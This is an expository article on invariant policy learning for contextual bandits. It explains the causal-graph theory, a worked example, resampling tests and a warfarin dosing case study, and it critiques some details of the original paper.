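# Invariant policy learning in contextual bandits: the work of Jonas Peters and coauthors

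## Choosing actions under changing conditions: the problem before 2021

Invariant policy learning is a statistical approach to learning decision rules, such as which dose of a drug to give to which patient, from records of past decisions. The rule is meant to work even in places that contributed no records, so it may use only variables whose relation to the outcome stays the same from place to place, even if this means ignoring variables that were useful in the original data. Sorawit Saengkyongam, Nikolaj Thams, Jonas Peters and Niklas Pfister introduced the approach in *Invariant Policy Learning*. They posted the paper as a preprint in June 2021, presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that year, and published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in July 2023.

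A statistician might learn a dosing rule from several hospitals' records of their patients, the doses they gave and how the patients fared. The rule may work well for further patients from the same hospitals but less well when another hospital adopts it, even if the original records contain no sign of the problem.

Warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too little and too much, is a real example. The COAG trial, as Asiimwe and Pirmohamed (2022) describe in *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, used a genetic dosing algorithm built mostly on data from White patients. African American patients in the genetic arm spent on average 35.2% of the time in the therapeutic range, against 43.5% for those dosed on clinical information alone, so adding genetic information made dosing worse for this group. Part of the reason, according to *Cardiovascular precision medicine*,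 is that the usual algorithms omit several variants of CYP2C9, a gene for an enzyme that breaks warfarin down. These variants are almost absent in people without African ancestry (Asiimwe and Pirmohamed, 2022), so data from a mostly White population could hardly have shown that they matter.

Hospitals also differ in ways that have little to do with biology. A dosing model from a single centre may learn local treatment habits instead of general clinical relationships, as the 2026 review *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* illustrates with models for the antibiotics vancomycin and linezolid. There is more evidence on prediction models. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of intensive-care records totalling 216,536 stays. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 of the 48 variables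 measured over time differed significantly on every summary statistic. One neural network trained on American records scored 0.676 on Swiss patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking by risk. The same kind of network trained on the Swiss records scored 0.748.

The 2025 meta-analysis *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found a smaller average drop in performance at new hospitals than earlier studies had suggested. But it measured performance with the same ranking score, which can miss large losses in usefulness. In one 2019 competition, the score fell only mildly at a new hospital, even though the predictions there had become less useful than no predictions.

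### Contextual bandits and logged data

The simplest mathematical model of a dosing decision is the *contextual bandit*. In each round, a decision maker sees context variables X (a patient's age, weight and test results), chooses an action A (a dose) and receives a reward R (a measure of how well the patient does). The next round involves a new patient, whom the previous decision does not affect. In full reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action also changes the situation in which the next action is chosen.

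A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | x) of each action a for each context x. Its value V(π) is the expected reward when π chooses the actions. A policy may always pick the same action for a given context, but the probabilities matter for learning.

Often nobody can try a new policy on patients, so all learning has to come from *logged data*, which are the contexts, actions and rewards recorded while an earlier *logging policy* π₀ was in use. Researchers call this setting offline, in contrast to online learning, where the policy changes as results come in. If a patient received the low dose, the logged data include the reward for that dose but not the reward the high dose would have produced. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, treat estimating such missing outcomes as the fundamental challenge of causal inference.

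A standard way round the gap is to reweight the records. Suppose the logging policy gave the high dose to 20% of elderly patients and the new policy would give it to 80% of them. Each elderly patient in the log who got the high dose then counts four times (0.8/0.2), and each who got the low dose counts a quarter (0.2/0.8). In general,

V(π) = E[ R · π(A | X) / π₀(A | X) ],

where the expectation is over data from the logging policy. The formula needs π₀ to have given some probability to every action that π might take. It also needs π₀ to have depended on nothing but the recorded context: if doctors chose doses on the strength of an impression they never wrote down, the weights are wrong.

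The formula also requires patients and their responses to come from the same distribution before and after the policy changes. This condition fails in the hospital example because the hospital changes too, and the weights correct only for the change of policy.

### Environments, hidden variables and causal graphs

An *environment* e is a setting, such as a hospital, a continent or a single user, with its own distribution of the variables. A *hidden variable* U is an unrecorded factor that affects the reward and perhaps the context too. The omitted gene variants in the warfarin case act as hidden variables because the algorithm does not receive them.

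A *structural causal model* then gives how each variable comes about. It consists of one equation per variable, with the variable's direct causes and some random noise on the right-hand side. A simple model of dosing across hospitals could be:

- U := noise
- X := h(U, e, noise)
- A := g(X, noise), where the policy determines g
- R := f(X, U, A, noise)

The sign := marks a direction, since changing U changes X but changing X does not change U. Each equation represents a mechanism that stays the same unless something intervenes on it, an assumption that Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) state in *External Validity*. Adopting a new policy replaces only the third equation, while moving to another hospital changes e, which here alters how the context arises. The function f does not depend on e, so a patient with given characteristics, recorded and hidden, responds to a given dose in the same way at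 every hospital.

The equations define a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and an extra node, e, that points to whatever the environment changes. *D-separation* is a rule for telling from this graph which variables carry information about which others, without knowing f, g or h. Two small graphs illustrate most of the rule.

In the chain Z → X → Y, Z could be a gene variant that determines an enzyme's activity, X, which determines the dose a patient needs, Y. The variant helps a doctor predict the dose, but it adds no information once the doctor has measured the enzyme's activity. Conditioning on X therefore blocks the path from Z to Y. It also blocks the path when X is a common cause of Z and Y, as in Z ← X → Y.

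A *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it (Z → X ← Y), behaves the opposite way. It blocks the path by default, so Z and Y are independent, and conditioning on it opens the path. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two fair coins and a witness who reports that at least one of them shows tails. Before the report, the coins are independent. After it, the first coin shows tails with probability 2/3, which rises to 1 if the second is heads and falls to 1/2 if the second is tails. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider can also open the path. Two variables are d-separated given a set S when S blocks every path between them, and they are then independent given S in every distribution that the graph can produce.

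The dosing model contains a collider at X, since both e and U point to it. Suppose U is an unrecorded genetic factor that makes the high dose beneficial, and X is a blood marker. Carriers of the factor have high readings at the first hospital. They have low readings at the second, because patients there take a supplement that lowers the marker in carriers without changing how they respond to the drug. Without a marker reading, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict whether a patient is a carrier. Conditioning on the marker opens the path e → X ← U → R, so a patient with a high reading is probably a carrier at the first hospital but probably not at the second.

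A policy learned at the first hospital will correctly give the high dose to patients with a high marker there, but at the second hospital the same rule will give it to the wrong patients. More data from the first hospital would only strengthen the evidence for that rule. The 2021 theory builds on this observation, since its invariant sets are, roughly, sets of context variables that leave no such path from e to R open.

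### Finding stable relations from data

In practice, the statistician does not know the causal graph. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published in 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed a method that works without it. It was already well known that the distribution of an outcome Y given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on variables other than Y. Their new idea was to reason in the other direction and use this stability to look for the causes.

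The procedure, *invariant causal prediction*, tests for each possible set S of predictors whether the relation between Y and the variables in S, including the distribution of the errors, is the same in all environments. It discards the sets that fail and keeps the variables common to all the sets that pass. If only {age, genotype} and {age, genotype, weight} pass, it returns age and genotype. The true set of direct causes will pass with high probability, so the variables kept will rarely include one that is not a cause.

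One of their examples comes from experiments that knocked out genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two datasets was no longer significant, so YPL273W passed as the sole predictor.

The method can be used without knowing what the interventions were or which variables they affected, but the environments must differ. If they are all alike, wrong sets pass as easily as right ones, and the sets that pass may have no variables in common. Peters and colleagues also dealt mainly with the case in which no hidden variable influences the outcome, which one cannot assume in the marker example.

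Others soon used invariance for prediction under changing conditions, where a forecast that stays accurate matters more than finding the causes. The natural target is then a single stable set, or some stable summary of the data, that predicts as well as possible, rather than the overlap of the accepted sets. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a version for machine learning called invariant risk minimization. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* as a search for a representation of the input on top of which the same simple predictor is the best one in every environment. The hope is that such a representation keeps what causally affects the outcome and drops accidental correlations.

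Predicting is easier than deciding because a forecaster's training data include the true outcome for every case, whereas logged bandit data include only the reward of the action taken. The choice of policy also affects which relations look stable. If the logging policy used the unstable marker to choose doses, the marker affects the actions and therefore the rewards, even if the analyst ignores it.

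### What was missing in 2021

Offline bandit theory could handle a change of policy by reweighting, but it normally assumed one fixed distribution. The obvious approach was to pool the records of all hospitals and learn one policy, and there was no general account of when this would fail.

Causal inference had a theory of moving results between populations, which Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability. In one of their examples, researchers want to apply the result of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, reweighting by age is enough. For instance, if the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in the young and 30 in the old, the overall effect is 16 points in Los Angeles, where 30% of people are old, and 22 in New York, where 60% are. In another version, the trial records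 language skill as a stand-in for age. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and merely acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would be a mistake.

An analyst cannot tell from the recorded data which of these two situations holds. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore require the analyst to supply a causal graph marked with the mechanisms that may differ between the populations, which they concede is more demanding than drawing the graph for one population. Their approach gives exact answers where such knowledge exists, but it often will not exist for a hospital with dozens of recorded variables and an unknown number of unrecorded ones.

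Two groups had meanwhile brought invariance into reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues studied families of environments with the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards, in which only the observations vary, as when somebody moves a robot's sensors or changes the lighting. They proved that, under their conditions, keeping only the variables that influence the reward directly or through later steps is enough. In a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, position and angle determine the immediate reward, but the learner also needs the velocities to predict later rewards. One of their conditions was that each observation uniquely determines the underlying state, which rules out a hidden factor like the one behind the blood marker. The main benefit of invariance in this setting is that the learner needs fewer training environments.

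Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, had an aim closer to that of the later work. They sought the policy with the highest reward in its worst domain, including domains not seen in training. Their method searches for a representation of the observations on which the same policy is optimal in every training domain. They hoped this representation would capture the "causes of successful actions". In their leading example, a simulated robot must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. It trains with red and green keys and then meets grey ones. Their method handled the new colour significantly better than standard training did.

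The robot can see the key's colour, however, and the colour does not affect the reward. A learner that had met enough colours might learn to ignore colour without using causal ideas, so it is hard to tell from this example how much those ideas help. Saengkyongam and his coauthors cited both papers and wrote that the connections with causality and invariance were not yet fully understood. They returned to the one-step bandit, where the question is more tractable, and argued that in this setting invariance matters only when relevant variables are unobserved.

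Peters and his coauthors were motivated by the limited use of bandit and reinforcement-learning methods in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, despite their success in online advertising, recommendation and pricing. They suggested that one reason might be the assumption that mechanisms do not change. They therefore judged a policy by its *robust value*, its expected reward in the environment where it does worst. As precedents for worst-case goals, they cited a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning by Javier García and Fernando Fernández and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues.

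Peters and his coauthors made more modest claims in the later version of their paper. In the ICML abstract, they wrote that their results provide "a solution to the environmental shift problem". In the later abstract, after a case study on warfarin records, they described their work as a step toward tackling it. They ended that version by calling the work a possible first step towards using invariance to build safer and more robust adaptive learning systems.

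## The 2021–2023 theory: when using fewer variables gives the best worst case

The model in *Invariant Policy Learning* generalizes the dosing model above. The logged data come from some of the environments, and the others have not been observed yet. X and U can each be several variables, which may affect one another as long as the graph has no cycles, and the number of actions is finite. An environment may change how the context and the hidden variables arise, but the reward equation, R := f(X, U, A, noise), is the same in every environment. U does not appear in the equation for A, so the model excludes doctors who act on unrecorded impressions, a problem other researchers have studied separately.

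Write V_e(π) for the expected reward of policy π in environment e. The robust value is then

V(π) = inf V_e(π), taken over all environments e,

where inf is the lowest value, or the limit if there is no lowest. The environments include the unobserved ones. The goal is to find the policy with the highest robust value from the logged data alone, which is impossible unless something connects the environments in the log to the rest.

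### When pooling is enough

Environments can differ greatly without making invariance necessary. Proposition 5 of the paper shows that if the recorded context explains all of the shift, meaning that X d-separates e from R, then the obvious approach is worst-case optimal. This approach pools the data, uses every variable to estimate the mean reward of each action at each x, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

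The proof is that if X explains the shift, the mean reward of action a at context x is the same in every environment, and so is the best action at x. A policy that always chooses this action is best in each environment, and therefore also has the best worst case. Average patient outcomes may still differ between hospitals because they treat different patients, but the best dose for a patient with a given record is the same at every hospital. In principle, data from a single hospital would be enough to learn the best policy, and pooling only adds more data.

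The condition holds if there are no hidden variables or only harmless ones. For example, a hidden factor that affects the reward only adds noise if it is unrelated to the context and equally common in every environment. Pooling goes wrong when environments differ in how common a hidden cause of the reward is or in how that cause relates to the context.

### A worked example

Example 1 in *Invariant Policy Learning* has one hidden variable, two context variables and two actions. The paper explains in words how a policy learned in one environment does harm in another. The rewards below are not from the paper but from a separate calculation, which uses the simplest coefficients:

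- U := noise
- X1 := γU + noise
- X2 := noise
- R := X2 + U + noise for action 0, and −(X2 + U) + noise for action 1

All the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The number γ differs between environments. Like the blood marker, X1 carries information about U, but how to interpret it depends on γ. An ideal policy would choose action 0 whenever X2 + U is positive. Always choosing the same action earns 0 on average.

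The best policy that uses only X2 chooses action 0 when X2 is positive. Its average reward is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, whatever γ is.

At γ = 1, X1 is useful. Half of its variance comes from U, so the best estimate of U is X1/2, and the best policy chooses action 0 when X2 + X1/2 is positive. If γ then changes and the policy does not, it earns

√(2/π) · (1 + γ/2) / √(1 + (γ² + 1)/4).

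The numerator 1 + γ/2 is the covariance between the policy's score, X2 + X1/2, and the quantity that determines the reward, X2 + U. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score.

| Environment | Policy using X2 alone | Policy tuned to γ = 1, using X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| γ = 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| γ = −1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| γ = −3 | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| X1 has variance 2, as at γ = 1, but no link to U | 0.80 | 0.65 |

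The tuned policy is better whenever γ is above 0.25. Below −2 it does worse than always choosing the same action, and for very large negative γ its reward approaches −0.80 because it gets the sign of U wrong almost every time. In the last row, X1 looks exactly as it did at γ = 1 but is pure noise, and the policy loses reward because this noise sometimes overrides X2.

### Invariant sets

As with the blood marker, a policy that uses X1 conditions on a collider and so opens the path e → X1 ← U → R. When X1 = 2, U is probably about 1 where γ = 1 and about −1 where γ = −1, so once X1 is known, the environment helps to predict the reward.

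X1 can also link e to R through another path, e → X1 → A → R, which exists only if the policy uses X1 to choose actions. The definition of invariance therefore uses a graph that keeps the arrows into A from a set S of context variables and drops those from all other context variables. The set S is *invariant* if it d-separates e from R in this graph.

In the paper's version of the example, the environment also shifts the mean of X2. The set {X2} is invariant because conditioning on X2 blocks the path from the environment to the reward through X2. No set containing X1 is invariant. The empty set is not invariant either, because a shift in X2 changes the average reward and a policy without context cannot adjust for it.

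An invariant set may contain variables that a hidden factor affects. In another of the paper's graphs, a variable X3 has an arrow from U but none from e, and {X2, X3} is invariant. A blood marker that reflected the genetic factor in the same way at every hospital would be like X3, and a policy could safely use it. A policy has to avoid variables that no invariant set can contain. The paper calls these variables "strongly non-d-invariant", but they are called "unstable" here. Under the paper's conditions, they are the variables that the environment alters directly and that also share a hidden cause with the reward, together with everything those variables affect.

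### What the theorems guarantee

Lemma 1 shows that the graphical definition of invariance has a consequence for rewards. If S is invariant and a policy uses only the variables in S, the expected reward given those variables is the same in every environment. The best action at each value of S is therefore also the same in every environment, and it can be learned from the data.

Proposition 1 has two parts. The first concerns policies that use only a given invariant set S. If one of these does best in the observed environments, no other does better in any environment, so none has a higher robust value. The second part compares different invariant sets and needs an extra condition on the hidden variables. Under that condition, π*, the invariant policy that does best in the observed environments, has the highest robust value of all invariant policies.

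This leaves the policies that use unstable variables. Theorem 1 has a modest guarantee and a strong one:

(i) In every environment, observed or not, π* earns at least as much as the best fixed action.

(ii) Under further conditions, no policy of any kind has a higher robust value than π*.

Part (i) holds because π* chooses the best action for each kind of patient. On average, this does at least as well as choosing one action for everybody, and Lemma 1 ensures that the choices stay correct in a new environment. However, a single action for everybody is a low benchmark. A hospital would want to know whether π* beats its current practice, which already uses the patient's record, and part (i) does not guarantee this.

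The proof of part (ii) replaces one environment with another. Take any policy π and any environment e. Suppose there is a confounding-removing environment f, in which the unstable variables carry no information about U, and suppose that X has the same distribution in f as in e. In f, the unstable variables add nothing to what the invariant ones reveal about the reward, so π cannot beat π* there. And π* earns the same in f as in e, because both the distribution of X and the expected reward given the invariant variables are the same. Hence

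V(π) ≤ V_f(π) ≤ V_f(π*) = V_e(π*).

This holds for every e, including the one where π* does worst, so V(π) ≤ V(π*). The last row of the table shows such an f for the environment γ = 1. The tuned policy drops from 0.98 to 0.65 there, while the policy using X2 alone stays at 0.80.

### What fails without each condition

**An invariant set must exist.** No set is invariant if the environment directly changes the distribution of a hidden variable that affects the reward, because no recorded variable can block the path e → U → R. This could easily happen with warfarin. The CYP2C9 variants that the usual algorithms omit are much more common in some populations than in others, so if the environments are continents, the environment changes how common these variants are. Recording ancestry would solve the problem only if ancestry alone explained why the variants are more common on some continents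 than on others.

There is also no invariant set if the environment affects the reward directly, which the model rules out by keeping f fixed. In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) gave an example in which the environment directly raises or lowers everybody's outcome by 2 and also reverses the relation between the context and a hidden variable. The benefit of treatment at a given x is 1 + x in both environments, so the right decision never changes. But no set is invariant, so the 2021 theory does not apply. Saengkyongam and colleagues proposed a weaker condition that covers this case.

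**Every hidden variable must affect the reward directly.** An appendix to *Invariant Policy Learning* gives a counterexample with four context variables and two hidden variables that affect only the context. There {X1, X4} and {X2, X3} are both invariant, but no set of three or more is. The reward a policy can get from either pair depends on how that pair's variables are distributed, which can change with the environment. One pair may therefore be better in the training data and the other in a new environment, and the training data can't show this in advance. When the condition holds, one invariant set contains all the others, and it is the best choice because extra stable information never lowers the best achievable reward.

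Part (ii) of Theorem 1 also fails in the counterexample, although part (i) still holds. The counterexample has no unstable variables, so even a single environment trivially satisfies the requirement for confounding-removing environments. With only one environment there is no shift to guard against, and a policy using all four variables may do better than a policy using either pair.

This condition looks hard to defend in a hospital. A laboratory's equipment may affect several test results at once without affecting how the patient responds to the drug, and the condition excludes this. It does allow a hidden factor that affects only one recorded variable, since that factor can count as the variable's noise.

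**Each environment needs a counterpart that removes the confounding and has the same distribution of X.** Having some environment that removes the confounding is not enough. Suppose the worked example has two environments, one with γ = 1 and X2 of mean 0, and the other with γ = 0 and X2 of mean 2. The policy using X2 alone earns 0.80 in the first and 2.02 in the second, while the tuned policy earns 0.98 and 2.00. Both policies do worst in the first environment, where X1 is helpful, so the tuned policy has the higher robust value even though X1 is useless in the second.

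The corresponding result for regression needs a weaker assumption. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) showed that one confounding-removing intervention is enough to make the causal function, which gives the effect of X on the outcome, the best predictor in the worst case. This is because the causal function has the same expected squared error in all the environments they consider, whereas a policy's reward depends on which patients arrive.

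Varying γ alone does not quite meet the condition either, because it also changes the variance of X1, which is 1 at γ = 0 and 2 at γ = 1. The condition does hold if environments can change the affected variables arbitrarily, which is the example the paper gives.

But the condition is not always necessary. Suppose the only environments are γ = 1 and γ = −1. Neither removes the link between X1 and U, and X has the same distribution in both. Whatever a policy gains from X1 in one environment it loses in the other, so no policy can earn more than 0.80 in both. An environment that reverses the link can therefore have the same effect as one that removes it. The condition concerns hospitals that have not been observed yet, so nobody can confirm it from the logged data.

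**X must have full support in every environment.** Every kind of patient that occurs in one environment must be possible in all the others. If no hospital in the log treated children, a policy could be optimal on the log however it treated children, since those choices would not affect its measured reward. Invariance does not solve this problem, because a relation can be the same in every environment even if the log does not cover its whole range.

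Christiansen and colleagues proved that this problem can be arbitrarily bad in regression if the true function may be any continuous function. For any candidate predictor and any chosen amount, there is a model that fits the training distribution perfectly and in which the candidate's worst-case error exceeds the best possible by at least that amount. Stronger assumptions can limit this excess error. For example, if the function cannot change faster than a known rate, the excess error has a limit that grows with the distance between the new cases and the old ones.

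### The cost of preparing for the worst

Even where all the conditions hold, the worst case may not be the right thing to optimise. If environments differ only slightly, an unstable variable can be useful in all of them, and a policy that drops it gives up reward without any benefit. Saengkyongam and colleagues make this point about their own approach. In one of their examples, two variables carry information about a hidden factor, with coefficients that vary between environments but stay between 0.9 and 1. Neither variable belongs to an invariant set of the kind their method looks for, yet using both is clearly better. If γ stayed in that range in the worked example, the tuned policy would earn at least 0.96 in every environment, compared with 0.80 for the policy using X2 alone.

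This does not contradict Theorem 1, since such a narrow range contains no confounding-removing environment, which the theorem requires. The theorem supports using the smaller set of variables only when the possible shifts are large enough to make the other variables useless or harmful.

*Invariant Policy Learning* acknowledges that unstable information can help in every environment when shifts are not too strong, but notes that in practice one may not know how strong they will be. The paper treats invariance as all or nothing. Some prediction methods trade some invariance for accuracy, and the paper suggests that future work could apply similar ideas to bandits. It adds that someone who knows more about the new environments may prefer a goal other than worst-case performance.

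Anchor regression, a method for linear prediction, is one such compromise. The user sets a limit on the size of the shifts, and the method finds the best worst-case predictor within that limit. The risk is that the user sets the limit too low. Christiansen and colleagues showed that a predictor designed for a given set of shifts does at least as well in the worst case as the causal function if the real shifts all belong to that set, but can do worse otherwise. In the worked example, the tuned policy never earns less than 0.87 for γ between 0.5 and 1.5, but a single new hospital with γ below 0.25 makes it the worse choice.

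## Learning an invariant policy from logged data, and the tests of 2021–2023

The theorems take the invariant sets as known, but in practice a statistician has to find them from logged data. Checking whether the reward given S has the same distribution in every environment in the log can reject sets that are in fact invariant. This is because invariance is defined for a policy that uses only S, and the logging policy may have used other variables too.

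In the worked example, suppose the logging policy chose action 0 with probability 0.8 when X1 was positive and 0.2 when it was negative. At every value of X2, the average reward is then 0.34 where γ = 1 and −0.34 where γ = −1, so {X2} looks unstable although it is invariant. The logging policy's reliance on X1 helped patients in one environment and harmed them in the other, and this effect reaches the reward along the path e → X1 → A → R.

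### Imitating another policy by resampling

The remedy comes from Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, a companion paper by the same four people. They draw a smaller sample from the log that looks as if a different policy had produced it, and then apply an ordinary test to that sample. For a test policy π_S that uses only S, each record gets the weight

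π_S(A | X_S) / π₀(A | X),

where X_S stands for the variables in S. This is the ratio that also serves to estimate the value of a new policy.

Suppose the test policy always chooses action 0. Records with action 1 have weight 0. Records with action 0 have weight 1/0.8 = 1.25 if X1 was positive and 1/0.2 = 5 if it was negative. The larger weight makes up for how seldom patients with a negative X1 received action 0. In the resampled data, X1 no longer affects the action, and the average reward at a given X2 is X2 in both environments.

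Weighting the records without resampling would be enough to estimate an average. But many tests, such as those based on ranks, use a statistic of the whole sample that cannot be written as a weighted average. Thams and colleagues also require the records in the resample to be distinct, because duplicates can make a test give the wrong result. An extreme example is a test of whether a distribution ever produces the same value twice.

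Their main theorem is that, in the limit, a test applied to the resampled data rejects with the same probability as it would on data collected under the test policy. The theorem requires the weights to have a finite second moment, which they do if the logging policy gave every action at least some fixed positive probability. It also requires the size of the resample to be o(√n), meaning that it grows more slowly than the square root of the number of records n. For 10,000 records, √n is only 100, so a test with this guarantee uses only a small fraction of the records.

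This limit is necessary in general. If the resample grows like n^0.6, for example, a sound test almost always rejects a true hypothesis in some cases with a finite second moment. A large resample uses up the records that are likely under the test policy and has to fill up with unlikely ones. In a simulation with 10,000 records, Thams and colleagues found that the error rate stayed at the intended 5% for resamples moderately larger than √n but not for much larger ones. They therefore suggest enlarging the resample until a separate test detects that its actions no longer follow the test policy. *Invariant Policy Learning* uses this heuristic, so the theorem does not strictly cover its experiments.

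If the weights have a known upper limit M, one can avoid the square root by keeping each record with probability equal to its weight divided by M. The remaining records are an exact sample from the test policy. In the example, M is 5, and about 2,000 of 10,000 records would remain. Thams and colleagues prove that the test then keeps its error rate exactly. A logging policy that gives every action some minimum probability guarantees such a limit, and *Invariant Policy Learning* already assumes a minimum to prove that its reward estimates converge. This simpler method therefore looks like the better choice for many bandit logs.

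### The learning algorithm

Proposition 2 of *Invariant Policy Learning* shows that testing a set S under one policy that uses only S is enough, provided that stability in the data reflects the causal graph. If the reward given S is stable under that policy, then S d-separates the environment from the reward, so the reward given S is also stable under every other policy that uses only S.

The algorithm goes through every subset S of the context variables:

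1. Resample the records of each environment to imitate the test policy.
2. Pool the resampled records and predict the reward from S, for instance by linear regression.
3. Compare the prediction errors across environments, and reject S if they differ significantly.
4. If S passes, use the original records to fit the best policy that uses only S, and estimate its expected reward.

The procedure returns the policy with the highest estimated reward, or nothing if every set fails. Step 3 compares the errors with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks them all together and checks whether some environments have systematically higher ranks than others.

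Ten context variables have 2^10 = 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. The paper suggests two ways to shorten the search. One is to first discard variables that do not help predict the reward. The other is a greedy search that starts from the empty set and adds or removes one variable at a time. It moves to the accepted neighbour with the highest reward or, if the test rejects all neighbours, to the one with the largest p-value.

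For step 4, the method needs the mean reward of each action a given the variables in S, which the paper writes Q(x, a). Lemma 2 of the preprint gives a formula for this that omits a factor. The correct identity, for each environment, is

Q(x, a) = E[ 1{A = a} · R / π₀(A | X) given X_S = x ]
= P(A = a given X_S = x) · E[ R / π₀(A | X) given X_S = x, A = a ],

where 1{A = a} is 1 if the logging policy chose a and 0 otherwise. The lemma averages the last expectation over the environments but leaves out the probability in front of it. If the reward is always 1 and the logging policy chose a for 20% of patients regardless of their context, the lemma's formula gives 5 instead of 1. Anyone who used it directly would overrate rare actions.

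The slip does not affect the algorithm, which never uses that formula. The algorithm fits a function f(x, a) by weighted least squares, minimising the sum of (f − R)² / π₀(A | X) over the records. At each x and a, the best fit is a weighted mean of the rewards, so any constant factor in the weights cancels. The paper's proof that the estimate converges to the right function does not rely on the lemma either.

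### What the search assumes

The search requires two conditions beyond those of the 2021 theory. The first is *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no stability that the causal graph does not imply. It would fail if the environment raised the reward along one path and lowered it by exactly the same amount along another. In linear models, exact cancellation has probability zero when the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution, but a near cancellation can be just as hard to detect in a limited sample.

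The other condition is that any set stable across the training environments is also stable across all the others. This condition is more worrying because it concerns hospitals that nobody has observed. Suppose the training hospitals all have γ = 1 and differ only in the mean of X2. Then {X1, X2} passes the test along with {X2}, and the algorithm chooses {X1, X2} because it earns 0.98 instead of 0.80 when X2 has mean zero. A sample that is too small has the same effect as hospitals that are too similar, because the test fails to reject sets it should reject. In both cases, the algorithm tends to choose the policy that simple pooling would have produced.

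The Kruskal–Wallis test also mainly detects shifts in the typical value of the errors, so in the worked example it can fail to detect the variable that should be removed. Suppose equal amounts of data come from γ = 1 and γ = −1, and the test policy always chooses action 0. The same value of X1 predicts opposite values of U in the two environments, so the pooled regression gives X1 no weight. The errors are then U plus noise, which has mean zero in both environments, and {X1, X2} passes the test however much data there is.

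A test policy that uses X1 solves the problem. If it chooses action 0 when X1 is positive and action 1 otherwise, the mean errors are 0.56 and −0.56. Proposition 2 allows any test policy, but it concerns the whole distribution of the reward. When the test compares only means, the choice of test policy can determine whether the method works. Using a fixed action as the test policy does the most harm when γ has the same sign in all the training hospitals, say 1 and 0.5. The errors still have mean zero, and policies that use {X1, X2} get a higher reward than those that use only {X2} in both hospitals, so the algorithm would usually select {X1, X2}.

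The paper offers two ways to choose the test policy. The simpler one tests each fixed action separately and corrects for the number of tests. This prevents shifts under one action from cancelling shifts under another, but it has the blind spot just described. The other takes more computation and searches for the policy that gives the smallest p-value. It searches on one half of the data and tests on the other half, so that chance patterns found in the search don't distort the test. The paper also mentions tests that compare whole distributions, which would detect more kinds of instability.

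### Simulations

Both simulations in *Invariant Policy Learning* use a model like the worked example, with three actions and environments that differ in both γ and the mean of X2. The model satisfies the theory's assumptions by design, so the simulations check the theory and the code but provide little evidence about real hospitals.

In one simulation, the invariant set was known in advance. Peters and his coauthors trained one policy on X2 and another on both variables, using 10,000 observations from either two or six training environments. They then measured each policy's *regret* in new environments, which is how much lower its reward was than that of the best policy for that environment. The regret of the policy using X2 alone stayed below a fixed level, while the other policy's regret had no such limit and could be much larger in environments far from the training ones.

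The worked example shows why. Knowing exactly how to use X1 adds at most 0.33 to the expected reward there, so a policy that ignores X1 loses no more than that. A policy that uses X1 wrongly can lose more if the mean of X2 can also shift, because a large X1 can override an X2 that clearly favours the other action.

The other simulation checked whether the test could find the invariant set. The logging policy used both variables. Peters and his coauthors ran the test 500 times at each of five sample sizes from 1,000 to 81,000 and counted how often it accepted each of the four possible sets. It accepted {X2} at a high rate at every sample size, while the rates for the empty set, {X1} and {X1, X2} fell as the sample grew. For the same total number of observations, the test rejected the wrong sets more often when there were more training environments.

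With fewer environments, the test accepted {X2} more often than the intended 95% of the time because it had to estimate the expected reward. When it used the true expectation, the rate was about 95%. The paper does not specify which test policy produced these results. X1 has mean zero in every simulated environment, so tests with fixed actions should have kept accepting {X1, X2}. The acceptance rate for that set fell instead, which suggests that the test policy depended on X1.

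### The warfarin study

The case study uses records that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected from about 5,700 patients, through 21 research groups on four continents. The records include the dose that turned out to be right for each patient, so one can calculate the reward of any dose, which is impossible with a real bandit log. One can then use these rewards to simulate a log and to score the policies learned from it.

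Peters and his coauthors divided the doses into low, medium and high, with about a third of the patients in each group. The reward depends on the distance between a patient's optimal dose and the median optimal dose of the chosen group. The printed formula is the distance itself, |Y − m(a)|, but it needs a minus sign, because maximizing the distance would favor the group whose median is furthest from the patient's optimal dose.

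The records do not include the continents, so Peters and his coauthors sorted the research groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients and treated the clusters as environments. They kept the ten variables that best predicted the optimal dose, of which four were demographic, four clinical and two genetic. They used the optimal doses to select these variables, but a hospital with only a bandit log would not have those doses. The simulated logging policy chose doses at random, with probabilities that depended on the patient's body mass index.

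They trained on three clusters at a time and tested on the fourth. They compared the invariant method with a policy that used all ten variables and with a predictive method that chose the sets of variables with the highest estimated reward, regardless of stability. All three did about equally well in every cluster. The paper takes this as a sign that invariance need not reduce reward. But the original records give no evidence of a benefit either, perhaps because the four clusters were too similar for pooling to fail.

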